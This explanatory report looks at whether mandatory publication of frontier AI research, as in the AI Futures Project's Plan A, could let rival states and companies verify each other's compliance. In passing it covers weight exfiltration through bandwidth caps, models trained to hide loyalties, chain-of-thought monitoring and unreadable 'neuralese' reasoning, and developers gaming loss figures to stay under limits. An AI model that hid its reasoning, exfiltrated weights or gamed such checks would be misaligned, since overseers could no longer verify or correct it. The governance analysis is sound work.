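# Mandatory Openness or Secrecy: Can Publishing AI Research Help Rivals Verify Each Other's Conduct?

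## What does it mean to verify AI development through openness?

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, do most of that work. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, American developers released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers released 30. Companies, rather than universities, built more than nine in ten of the notable models released worldwide that year.

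Researchers and officials who worry about AI have proposed limits such as a cap on the computing power used for a single model, or a ban on training methods that make a system harder to oversee. Any such limit puts the developer that obeys it at a disadvantage. Companies and states that might accept a limit together therefore have good reason to refuse it alone, and each will want to know that the others are complying. Mandated openness, a legal or treaty duty to publish AI research, is one proposed solution, and is meant to let every developer monitor the others.

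### Why a limit needs checking

Suppose two rival companies would each rather both hold back than both race, but each would do best by racing while the other holds back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and if the companies play it only once, both race. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that repeated play can make cooperation possible, provided each side can detect and punish the other's cheating.

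A small worked example shows how much hangs on the speed of detection. Say a company earns 3 a month while both sides keep the limit, 1 a month in an open race, and 5 in any month when it cheats against a rival that is still holding back. Call these amounts R, P and T. The company values earnings a month from now at a fraction δ of earnings today. Its rival takes k months to discover a breach and then drops the limit for good. Cheating fails to pay if

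δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these numbers the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the limit holds when breaches are detected within six months (0.9⁶ is about 0.53) but fails when detection takes seven (0.9⁷ is about 0.48). If breaches are never detected, the left-hand side approaches zero and no promise holds.

The real case is probably harsher than the example, which assumes that the cheat's advantage ends once the rival finds out. In AI, a few months' lead might last beyond that point. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with "breakout time", roughly how long a state would need to make a weapon. Harack and colleagues note that it affects how often inspections have to happen.

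### Transparency, monitoring and verification

Transparency, monitoring and verification are different things, though people often use the words as synonyms. A party is transparent when it makes information about itself available to others. Monitoring means gathering information about another party over time, with or without that party's help. In mutual monitoring, rivals watch one another's conduct directly. Verification means establishing, without relying on trust, whether a party is keeping to a rule or agreement. It therefore requires a rule specific enough to tell whether it has been broken, and evidence that the party under scrutiny could not easily fake.

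Suppose a treaty caps the computing power used for any one model. A company publishes a paper describing a model well under the cap, which is transparency, and a rival government studies satellite pictures of the company's new data centre, which is monitoring. Neither step verifies that the company is complying, because the paper may leave out a second, larger training run, and the pictures show a building and its power supply but not what the chips are computing. Limits on warships were easier to verify. Harack and colleagues observe that the naval treaties of the early twentieth century managed without inspections because nobody thought a state could hide a naval build-up.

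The same problem arises between companies. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked how a developer could confirm that its competitors follow good practice and don't cut corners to get ahead. Their answer centers on verifiable claims, which are statements that could turn out false and that people can assess using evidence and arguments. "We build AI responsibly" is not verifiable in this sense, but "None of our models used more than this much computing power" is, although such a negative is hard to prove.

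Inspectors who see enough to judge compliance usually see other things too. Harack and colleagues regard this conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention lacks a formal verification protocol, in part because effective inspection would have meant gathering information on civilian biotechnology firms, potentially including their trade secrets. Mandated openness deals with the conflict by giving up most of the secrecy of research.

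### What a developer can publish, and who can receive it

To build a model, a developer runs training algorithms over a large body of data on specialised chips. This produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The work also produces code, logs and test scores. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues stress in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a laboratory can decide separately what to release, when, and to whom.

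| Item | What an observer could learn | What a competitor could gain | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | What the finished model can do, by testing it directly | The model itself, ready to run and adapt | The public, or auditors who test the model under guard |
| Algorithms and code | Which methods the developer uses, including any that a rule forbids | Better ways to train and run its own models | The public, or auditors and a rival government in confidence |
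| Training data | Whether the model learned from forbidden material or from the tests themselves | A costly ingredient, ready for reuse | Auditors, or the public where privacy and copyright allow |
| Records of training runs | How much computing each run used, when, and for what purpose | Knowledge of which experiments worked and which failed | A rival government and auditors, or the public |
| Test results | How capable and how safe the developer found the model | A target, and a measure of how far behind it is | The public, with full methods for auditors |
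| Incident reports | Where safeguards failed in practice | Mistakes to avoid, and perhaps weaknesses to exploit | Competitors through a shared channel, regulators, or the public |

Code and records of training runs matter most for verifying a limit on AI development, since a breach would leave traces there. Competitors would want the same material. Test results and incident reports reveal much less to them, but are also weak evidence of whether a developer has stayed within the limit.

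The trade-off also depends on who receives the information. Competitors can spot a suspicious training run and have a motive to report it, but they also stand to gain the most from what they read. A rival government can retaliate, so informing it helps with enforcement. Appointed auditors can examine sensitive material and report only their verdict, but everyone else has to trust them. Publishing openly reaches all of these groups, as well as people who aren't bound by any agreement.

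Disclosure is also permanent. A laboratory can release withheld research later, as Wasil and colleagues point out, but it cannot take back what it has released. If an agreement collapsed after two years, the rivals could stop publishing but would keep everything they had learned from one another.

### Research versus weights, duty versus habit

Much of the public argument about openness concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Releasing weights differs from publishing research. Someone with the weights can run the model, but cannot tell from them how much computing went into it or which methods produced it. Published research does not include a model to run, but a reader with enough chips and data can try to build a comparable one. An algorithmic insight, meaning knowledge of how to train or run models better, is often short enough to remember and repeat, while a thief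 would have to copy very large files to steal weights.

Developers often release a model's weights but keep the research private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. It also describes a full release, in which a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code of a national model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends the reverse arrangement in its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*. Its proposal for "total research transparency" would make nearly all frontier research public at once while keeping the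 weights secured.

Mandatory publication differs from voluntary publication mainly in what outsiders can infer when a developer doesn't publish. When publication is voluntary, a missing paper could mean a trade secret, a failed experiment, a busy research team or a hidden project, and outsiders can't tell which. When it is mandatory, a missing paper is itself a breach, though someone has to be able to notice that it is missing. A mandate also reduces the competitive disadvantage of publishing, because a company that shares its research gets to see its rivals' research too.

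A developer's habit of openness is risky for a rival to rely on, because the developer can drop it just when outsiders most want to look. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes current practice mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and little to industry-wide incentives. The spread of transparency scores from Wan and colleagues fits that explanation, with IBM at 95 out of 100 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each.

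### How leading developers came to withhold their methods

AI researchers long took open publication for granted, and companies published openly too. OpenAI's 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and described its training data. In 2022, DeepMind's paper on its Chinchilla model showed how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. Wasil and colleagues think this finding may have enabled more groups to build powerful language models. Companies began to withhold more in 2023. That March, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. The same year, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested to *TIME* that the industry's culture of open publication might have to end,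 and Anthropic wrote that it rarely published work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

This retreat has since become the norm at the frontier, even as the total number of AI publications keeps growing. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had no released training code. In 2025, Stanford HAI reports, developers withheld the training code for 80 of 95 notable models and made it open source for 4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. The average score on the index that Wan and colleagues compile fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop is due to changes in the index, which rewrote its indicators in 2025 and added low-scoring companies such as xAI. Those changes less easily explain individual cases. Meta's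 score fell from 60 to 31, and AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they fear that findings could reveal trade secrets.

### Two claims and a precedent

Mandatory openness would reverse this retreat, and the argument for it is that openness makes cheating visible. To support an agreement, publication has to expose a breach to someone able to respond, and soon enough for the response to matter. Opponents argue that openness also spreads capabilities, both to the parties and to people outside the agreement. Both claims may well be true, since detail that lets a rival check a training run may also let that rival repeat it. The choice therefore depends on how much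 cheating publication would expose and how much faster it would let others catch up.

AI offers little evidence on either amount, because no state has yet compelled developers to publish their frontier research. Cryptography, the science of protecting information with codes, has a longer record. Governments feared that published cryptographic methods would help their enemies. They tried secrecy, then voluntary review before publication, and finally tolerated open research. An observer can therefore compare what happened under each policy within a single field.

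Cryptographers also had a theory of openness well before those disputes. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy captures its design. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, trace how that principle spread through computer security and ask what AI developers could learn from it. They concede that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because it also keeps out the people who would have found the flaws. That argument is about finding faults in a design, which is different from detecting a rival's broken promise. The history of cryptography is therefore probably more useful for understanding what publication spreads and which errors it exposes than for judging whether it can reveal cheating.

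## How would compulsory publication let rivals check each other?

The most detailed design for compulsory publication is part of *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way, and they delay building it until 2040. The group recommends this path, which it calls Plan A, without expecting governments to adopt it, but it does intend the consequences it describes as predictions.

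Besides publication, Plan A would give American and Chinese officials direct access to each other's data centres, enough for each government to verify the deal even if the public saw nothing. The group wants the research published mainly because it expects governments and companies to make better decisions when outsiders can examine the evidence, and because it thinks secrecy makes power easier to abuse. It sees better detection of cheating as a further benefit.

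### The deal and its data centres

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) explains how it would begin. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. They trace existing chips through customer records and the enormous power supplies that large data centres need. They then move the chips into licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. Any chips a state hides fall outside the publication system.

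Some licensed data centres, called inference data centres, run only approved models, which serve chatbots, robots and most other commercial uses. Users can send in any request, but only the model's verified output comes out. Training runs and experiments take place in separate research data centres, where the duty to publish applies. This separation narrows the search for forbidden training, provided inspectors can confirm that the inference centres run only approved models.

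Companies would still own and run their own equipment. Each research data centre would be a campus that several companies share. American and Chinese auditors there would use monitoring devices to make sure that every company's machines log what they do. The logs would go into two databases inside the campus, and a third database, open to everyone, would record what passes in and out.

| Database | What it holds | Who can read it |
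|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Model weights, the numbers a model computes as it runs, some datasets and some training settings | Nobody, including the company's own staff |
| Transparent internal | Everything else, including code, prompts and the working text that models write as they reason | Researchers who are physically on the campus |
| Public | All information that enters or leaves the campus, including researchers' commands and outsiders' queries | Anyone |

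Members of the public can request anything in the transparent internal database, such as a file of code or a short report that an AI model writes after searching the logs. Anyone can also buy computing time on the campus and use it as the companies' own researchers do, to follow a training run in progress or to experiment on a partly trained model. This access goes well beyond ordinary scientific publishing, where someone who doubts a result usually needs their own chips to repeat the experiment, and very few people have enough to do so at the frontier.

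### How fast information can leave

The plan caps the data leaving the campus at about one megabyte per second and auctions that capacity to anyone who wants to bring something out. The system copies everything that leaves into a free online database, which gives readers a reason to wait for somebody else to pay for the same file. A company with something to hide could also buy capacity just to keep others from using it. Auditors inside the campus would not need to bid, which limits the damage.

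The cap allows 86.4 gigabytes out a day, or nearly 29 million pages of plain text at three kilobytes a page. That is ample for code, papers and reports.

Weights are much larger. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, an essay on how to stop their theft, notes that current models can have trillions of parameters, which means terabytes of data. It also points out that the weights can leave a building only physically or through its internet connection. At the full rate, the times are:

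- 1 terabyte: 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days
- 10 terabytes: 10,000,000 seconds, or about 116 days

By itself, a cap of one megabyte per second would delay a thief for weeks or months. Alexander writes that taking the weights out over the network "would take decades", but at that speed this would be true only if the files were enormous. The connection would carry about 630 terabytes in twenty years. A one-terabyte model would take that long only if the thief were limited to about 1.6 kilobytes per second, less than 0.2% of the capacity.

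Other parts of the design might do that. A thief would have to keep winning the auction for days, and every byte would be copied into the public database, where people should notice a long stream of unexplained data. The thief could disguise the weights as ordinary reports, but disguised data usually takes up far more space than the original, so the theft would take longer. Alexander's figure is more plausible for a thief who has to stay hidden than for one who can use the whole connection.

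The cap doesn't prevent physical theft. To address that, Alexander mentions searching people for USB drives as they come and go. The cap also can't apply to the channel that normally carries finished models' weights from the research centres to the inference centres, which must be much faster and needs its own protection.

The AI Futures Project wants the weights to be secure against a hostile state. Security specialists call the highest standard Security Level 5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines as protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. The AI Futures Project thinks protecting algorithmic insights to the same standard would be incredibly difficult, because researchers can leave with them in their heads. Plan A therefore focuses on securing the weights and does not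 require most algorithms to be kept secret.

### From a published log to a complaint

Suppose the two governments ban developers from training a model on its chain of thought, the working text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. People can read this text for signs of trouble, but if training rewards text that looks acceptable, the model may produce acceptable text whatever it does next. According to Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, many companies have said they intend to avoid much training pressure of this kind, and several have reported applying it by accident (*Total research transparency would be nice*, 2026).

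A company then starts a training run that breaks the ban. The code that scores the model's answers goes into the transparent internal database, together with the prompts and chains of thought. A researcher at a rival company pays for a query that lists every run whose scoring code reads the chain of thought. The result is only a few kilobytes and also appears in the public database, so other people can follow it up. One of them requests the code, and another buys computing time to compare the model's chains of thought from before and after the run.

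The rival company then complains to the American and Chinese regulators, who can send auditors to inspect the machines. The accused company might reply, perhaps truthfully, that the scoring code contained a bug, but it could not plausibly deny that the run took place. Publication establishes what happened, but regulators still have to decide whether to stop the run and what to do if the company's own government takes its side.

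In the first section's worked example, a limit lasted only if rivals discovered breaches within six months. Here the evidence would exist from the first day of the run, and a reader could find it within days if the logs were complete and someone thought to look.

Governments could use the same evidence to write new rules. One side might see a training method that it dislikes but that no rule forbids. In that case, the AI Futures Project writes in a passage Cotra quotes, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it".

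### Many readers, some of them competitors

A developer that faces only a few auditors can learn which logs they check and how overworked they are, and plan its cheating around that. The AI Futures Project argues that a developer couldn't do this with the public, because it couldn't predict what analyses strangers would run on the logs, including analyses run a year later with better tools. Any false record would have to withstand methods of checking that nobody had thought of when the developer wrote it.

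Numbers help too. If each reader independently has a probability p of noticing a breach, the probability that at least one of n readers notices it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Five skilled auditors, each with a 20% chance of spotting a breach, would catch it about 67% of the time, while five hundred casual readers with a 1% chance each would do so more than 99% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the readers work independently. If all 500 put the same question to the same AI model, they will mostly miss the same things, and the chance of detection will be much closer to that of a single reader. If each reader also has a 1% chance of making a false accusation by mistake, the regulators should expect about five of them, and some competitors might make false accusations on purpose. A public regime would still need competent auditors, partly to assess the public's reports.

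Competitors are probably the most useful readers of published logs. Cotra thinks they have perhaps the most relevant expertise and the best incentives, and that they could object while a breach was still going on. They already know what a normal training run looks like, and they would read the logs anyway to learn from them, so the regime would not have to pay them to do it.

However, while a company will report a practice that gives its rival an advantage, it may keep quiet about one that the whole industry relies on. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would remain biased against rules that bind all of them, and gives this as one reason to publish to everyone, not only to other developers and chosen experts. An academic with no model to sell has less to lose by pointing out a shortcut that every company takes.

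### Finding hidden loyalties

A company could train a model to secretly favour its owner, a political party or a government. Tests of the finished model might miss this, especially if the loyalty affected its behaviour only in rare situations. Instilling this loyalty would take deliberate work, such as choosing examples for the model to imitate or writing code that rewarded the desired answers. If the company published its training record, outsiders could search it for that work and test partly trained versions of the model to find out when its behaviour changed.

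This would also apply to governments. American auditors might overlook a loyalty that their own government liked, and Chinese auditors might be too busy to notice it, or might not care. Once the record is public, the two governments would have to collude to hide the loyalty, and the AI Futures Project believes that the need to collude basically eliminates the threat.

That conclusion seems too strong for the current design. The opaque database holds some of the training datasets, which no person can read directly. If the examples that taught the loyalty were in one of them, the public record would show that the company had used the dataset but not what was in it. Experiments on the model might still reveal the change, but the searcher would have to guess which situations to test, the same difficulty that made the finished model hard to check.

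Publication could also discourage companies from collecting evidence. The AI Futures Project concedes that a developer that has to publish every result may avoid research that could embarrass it, such as tests for bad behaviour, and do safety work for show. Rivals could see from the logs that it had not run the tests, but not what the tests would have found.

### Problems that outsiders did not know to ask about

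Cotra's case for total research transparency comes from her work assessing AI companies with their cooperation. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, she and her colleagues had to justify each question in advance by connecting it clearly to the risk that a model would act against its developers' intentions. They already worried that models might reason in a form that people can't read, so they could ask a company about that, but they could not ask it to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on whatever seemed odd. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked, without having the blueprints.

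With open access, outside researchers would not need to predict which facts matter. They could read widely, notice something unexpected and discuss it with anyone. Cotra found such discussions valuable because, once METR could talk to more people about its findings, those people raised many considerations that the small group inside had missed. Experts don't yet agree on what dangerous training looks like, so this may be the best argument for publishing research rather than answers to a fixed list of questions.

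Cotra goes further: once people agree that a practice is necessary or frightening, she says, checking for it would be "almost trivial", because anyone could look. She adds that the rules could be worded less exactly, since informed outsiders could object when a company violated their spirit. This argument is less convincing for rivals who distrust each other. Two governments can look at the same training run and disagree about whether it put "too much" pressure on the chain of thought, and a government that wants to protect its own company will choose the lenient reading. Access to the same facts shortens that dispute but may not settle it.

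She doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole scheme, because it would eliminate extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the United States' lead over China. She thinks a narrower system of outside auditing is more likely.

### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's loss record

No developer publishes on anything like the scale of Plan A, but OpenAI provided a small example in November 2026. It released figures for its pretraining loss, which companies normally keep to themselves. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: take the probability that the model gave to each correct token, take the negative natural logarithm,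 and average the results. In symbols,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th one. A lower loss is better. OpenAI calls this figure log-perplexity. Its values, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Converted back into probabilities, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a 37% chance and the mathematical model gave it 47%.

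OpenAI's purpose was much like Plan A's. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the numbers would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent. He suggested that developers adopt common limits, defined partly by loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

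Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which plots the losses of 13 models against their release dates. OpenAI had measured these losses on a fixed sample of its own code. The paper fits two straight segments to the points, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

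A rival government would want to know that, and outsiders had worked it out almost at once from a single chart. But this was an easy test, because OpenAI was not trying to hide the acceleration and pointed it out in its own post. There was also no agreed limit for the company to break, so METR was monitoring OpenAI's progress rather than verifying its compliance.

The release also left METR unable to check several things that affect how to interpret the acceleration. Raschka wished for the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from using more chips and how much from better methods, which anyone enforcing an agreement that limited only one of them would need to know. The test text was OpenAI's own code, so METR could not repeat the measurements and had to accept the company's figures.

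The measurements were also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI had changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart might not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide some of the earlier progress and make the later acceleration look too steep. He also reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI had acknowledged that its test sample was small. The fit also used only about a dozen points, so errors in a few of them could noticeably affect it.

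Under total research transparency, METR could have looked up the computing used for each run, examined the token scheme and bought time on the models to measure them on text it chose. It could do none of this with only a series of numbers. Even so, within eight days of the release, different readers had publicly identified most of these weaknesses, which somewhat supports the argument about many readers.

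On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as answering OpenAI "in kind". Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also warned against relying on loss as a limit, because it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. For open-weight models, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that capability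 at a constant loss rose about half as fast as capability among the best of those models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). He was unsure whether the result would carry over to closed models. If it did, a rival watching only the loss would miss a large part of a developer's progress.

A developer could also manipulate the figure. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Kaplan argued that a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, and so stay under a limit while giving up almost nothing. An outsider with the training code could look for such an adjustment, but one who had only the loss curve would think the company had slowed down.

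## What could a developer or state still hide?

A complete log would settle most of the doubts that OpenAI's loss figures left open, but only for the machines that produced it. Even if Plan A's databases recorded everything that happens on a research campus, a rival could still wonder whether there is another campus. This completeness problem arises because a published record shows only what a developer did at the sites it declared, so it cannot rule out activity elsewhere.

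Imagine an American official who thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties to an agreement. She reads a year of Chinese logs and finds nothing wrong. A covert project would run on other machines, so the logs would look clean either way, and her estimate should stay at 20%. Inspectors then count China's chips. Assume that the count always balances if China is honest, and that a covert project would make it come up short four times in five. If the count balances, the chance of a project falls to

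(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

Another ten years of clean logs would not have done that. Likewise, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that current laws requiring developers to report on themselves don't remove the need for outside verification.

### Why publication needs a count of chips

Chips are easier to count than experiments because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations brief. Sales also leave records that the buyer doesn't control. *AI chips*, a set of open databases from the research group Epoch AI, already estimates sales from financial reports and company disclosures. These estimates cover what manufacturers sold, but verifying compliance with a treaty would also require knowing where the chips are now.

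Readers need the chip count to tell whether the logs cover all the computing time available. A campus with a million chips has 720 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its logs cover only 650 million, the operator has to explain the other 70 million. Some chips may have been idle or broken, or a training run may have gone unlogged.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who also helped write Plan A, propose bookkeeping of this kind for companies that agree to devote less of their computing to making models more capable. Each company would log every job and its chip-hours, then publish the total chip-hours for each type of work. Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

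Published research also helps the people counting chips. If outsiders know a developer's methods, they can estimate how much computing each of its models should have needed. If a state suddenly began using a model far better than its published research could explain, its rivals would have a reason to look for hidden chips. If the research were secret, they couldn't tell whether the improvement came from a hidden data centre or a better method.

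The count will probably become less useful with time. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander warns that as chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous model that once took a city-sized data centre may need only the kind of hardware that a university owns. Anyone could then be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, which he thinks would make an agreement that works without trust impossible. This is partly why he wants the deal to achieve its purpose within a couple of decades.

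### How much a covert project could do

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate what would slip through.

| Estimate | Figure | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips that the two governments could trace | About 98.5% | Most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to the rest |
| Computing available to a covert project | About 30 times less than the leading companies had before the deal | A state prepares competently, before the deal, to divert chips |
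| Chance that such a project reaches AI better than top human experts, undetected, before 2040 | About 10% | Computing drives most progress, and monitoring stops the project from using licensed models for its research |
| Chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then | About 50% | The group's judgement of how long rivals would keep to it |

In the scenario, the world's computing power at the start of 2029 equals about 200 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), and roughly half of it goes to AI research and development. The covert project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s. If that is one-thirtieth of what a leading company had, the company had about 15 million.

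These numbers depend on who holds the missing chips. The untraced 1.5% of the world's stock would be 3 million chips, six times the covert project's 500,000. A project that gathered all of them would have a fifth as many chips as a leading company, rather than a thirtieth. That seems unlikely, because the chips would belong to many owners in many countries. A state that hid 1.5% of a national stock of 33 million would have about 500,000. But the 10% estimate would have to rise if one government could collect other countries' missing chips as well as its own.

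The declared sites may deserve as much suspicion as the hidden ones. Dean and Larsen hope to achieve a 6% error. If that means 6% of all of a company's computing, it would come to 900,000 chips for a company with 15 million, nearly twice the covert project's supply. The error should be smaller under Plan A, because its logs would be much fuller than the totals Dean and Larsen discuss, but even a fairly small error could matter.

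Nobody has traced chips on this scale, so all of these figures are forecasts. *Additional Research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the plan's own assessment, many systems essential to verification don't exist yet and some core work has not started. The deal nevertheless needs declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI computing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, is more optimistic. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing is in large data centres that their owners could declare, and that the initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

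By the group's own estimates, the deal is about five times as likely to break down as a covert project using hidden chips is to win undetected. Alexander cites the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The United States left in 2018 even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, so better detection would not have saved the agreement.

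### What happened when states declared their biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling germ weapons, provides the closest thing to a test of publication as verification. It took effect in 1975 without any inspectors. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty included no way to settle the dispute.

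Doubts of this kind led the members to agree on a set of confidence-building measures in 1986, which they extended in 1991. These are political commitments rather than legal ones. Every year each government is supposed to tell the others about its high-security laboratories, biological defence programme, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. It is also supposed to declare any past work on weapons. One measure encourages scientists to publish research related to the treaty in journals that all members can obtain, which is much weaker than requiring them to publish.

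Many governments never took part. Fewer than twenty sent a declaration in the first year, 1987. By 1995, about 70 of the 139 members had sent at least one, and only 11 had done so every year. Annual participation didn't reach half of the membership until the early 2020s. Other members could therefore infer as little from a missing declaration as rivals can from a missing paper when publication is voluntary.

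The Soviet Union sent declarations describing defensive work while it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Other governments learned the programme's extent from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Iraq's biological weapons programme came to light through import records. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found records showing that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. This was far more than hospitals could have used, and Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 it admitted that it had made biological weapons agents. The inspectors had compared a supplier's figures with the user's story, as Plan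 A would do for chips. But they also had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated state, and neither China nor the United States would accept such powers.

The declarations had some value. In 1992 Russia used the form for past programmes to acknowledge the Soviet offensive work, although Britain and the United States thought its account incomplete. Preparing a declaration makes a government find out what its own laboratories are doing. It also creates a record that others can compare with later discoveries. When American journalists revealed in 2001 that the United States had carried out biological defence projects without declaring them, critics could point to the omission as well as to the work.

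This record is strong evidence against relying on publication alone, but weaker evidence against Plan A, which would make publication compulsory and add inspectors and a count of chips. Advanced chips are also easier to count than bacteria, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample but can't produce a data centre's worth of chips that way.

### Records that nobody can read

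The biological declarations had few readers. United Nations staff collected and circulated them but did not assess them, and many were left untranslated, so other governments' experts couldn't read them. AI logs would be much larger. If 100,000 AI agents on a campus each wrote 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, they would produce 20 megabytes of text a second. Plan A lets out one megabyte a second, so the public could see at most 5% of the text in its original form, even if nothing else were released.

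Most readers would therefore rely on AI models inside the campus to search and summarise the logs. This is the AI Futures Project's main way of handling the volume of logs, and it means readers would place some of their trust in the model instead of the developer. Alexander describes a partial remedy, in which models from other companies and countries would watch each developer's AIs and report anything suspicious to people. A developer would find it harder to corrupt a model that its rival had trained.

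Better reviewers won't help if a model reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, which researchers call "neuralese." Competing companies each have a reason to investigate neuralese in case a rival does so first, even if they would all prefer to keep models' reasoning readable. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* argues that publishing research removes much of this incentive, because a company that developed neuralese would make its own models harder to monitor while its competitors got the benefit at once. If only auditors saw the research, the company could keep the advantage and would also have a motive to persuade its government that the method was safe.

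That argument is good for companies whose main advantage is their methods, but less convincing where the advantage comes from a private dataset or more chips, which rivals can't copy from a log. It also fails if every developer decides that neuralese is worth having, because they might then all publish records that satisfy the rule but that no human can follow.

### Safety research for show

Even complete and readable records would not include the tests that a company avoided because the results might embarrass it. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls this "safety theater". Plan A's best reply is that outsiders with computing time on the campus could do the research themselves. An academic could measure how often a model deceives its users even if the company had chosen not to. Plan A also predicts a huge increase in the number of safety researchers with access to the latest models. A company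 that expected outsiders to find a fault would also have less reason to avoid looking for it.

The reply works better for faults that are easy to test for than for those that only an insider would suspect. An engineer who notices something odd halfway through a training run may be the only person who knows that a test is worth doing. She might be more willing to run it if only a small group of auditors would see the result. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* recognises this as an advantage of filtered transparency, where auditors see the research and the public sees only redacted reports. Regulators could also make it a breach to skip certain tests, but a company could then run only those tests.

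A similar problem arises if an agreement limits research on capabilities but not research on safety. Companies then have a reason to call their work safety research, and some projects are both. Dean and Larsen propose rules for distinguishing the two. Open records would let outsiders dispute a label, though they might not agree on the right one.

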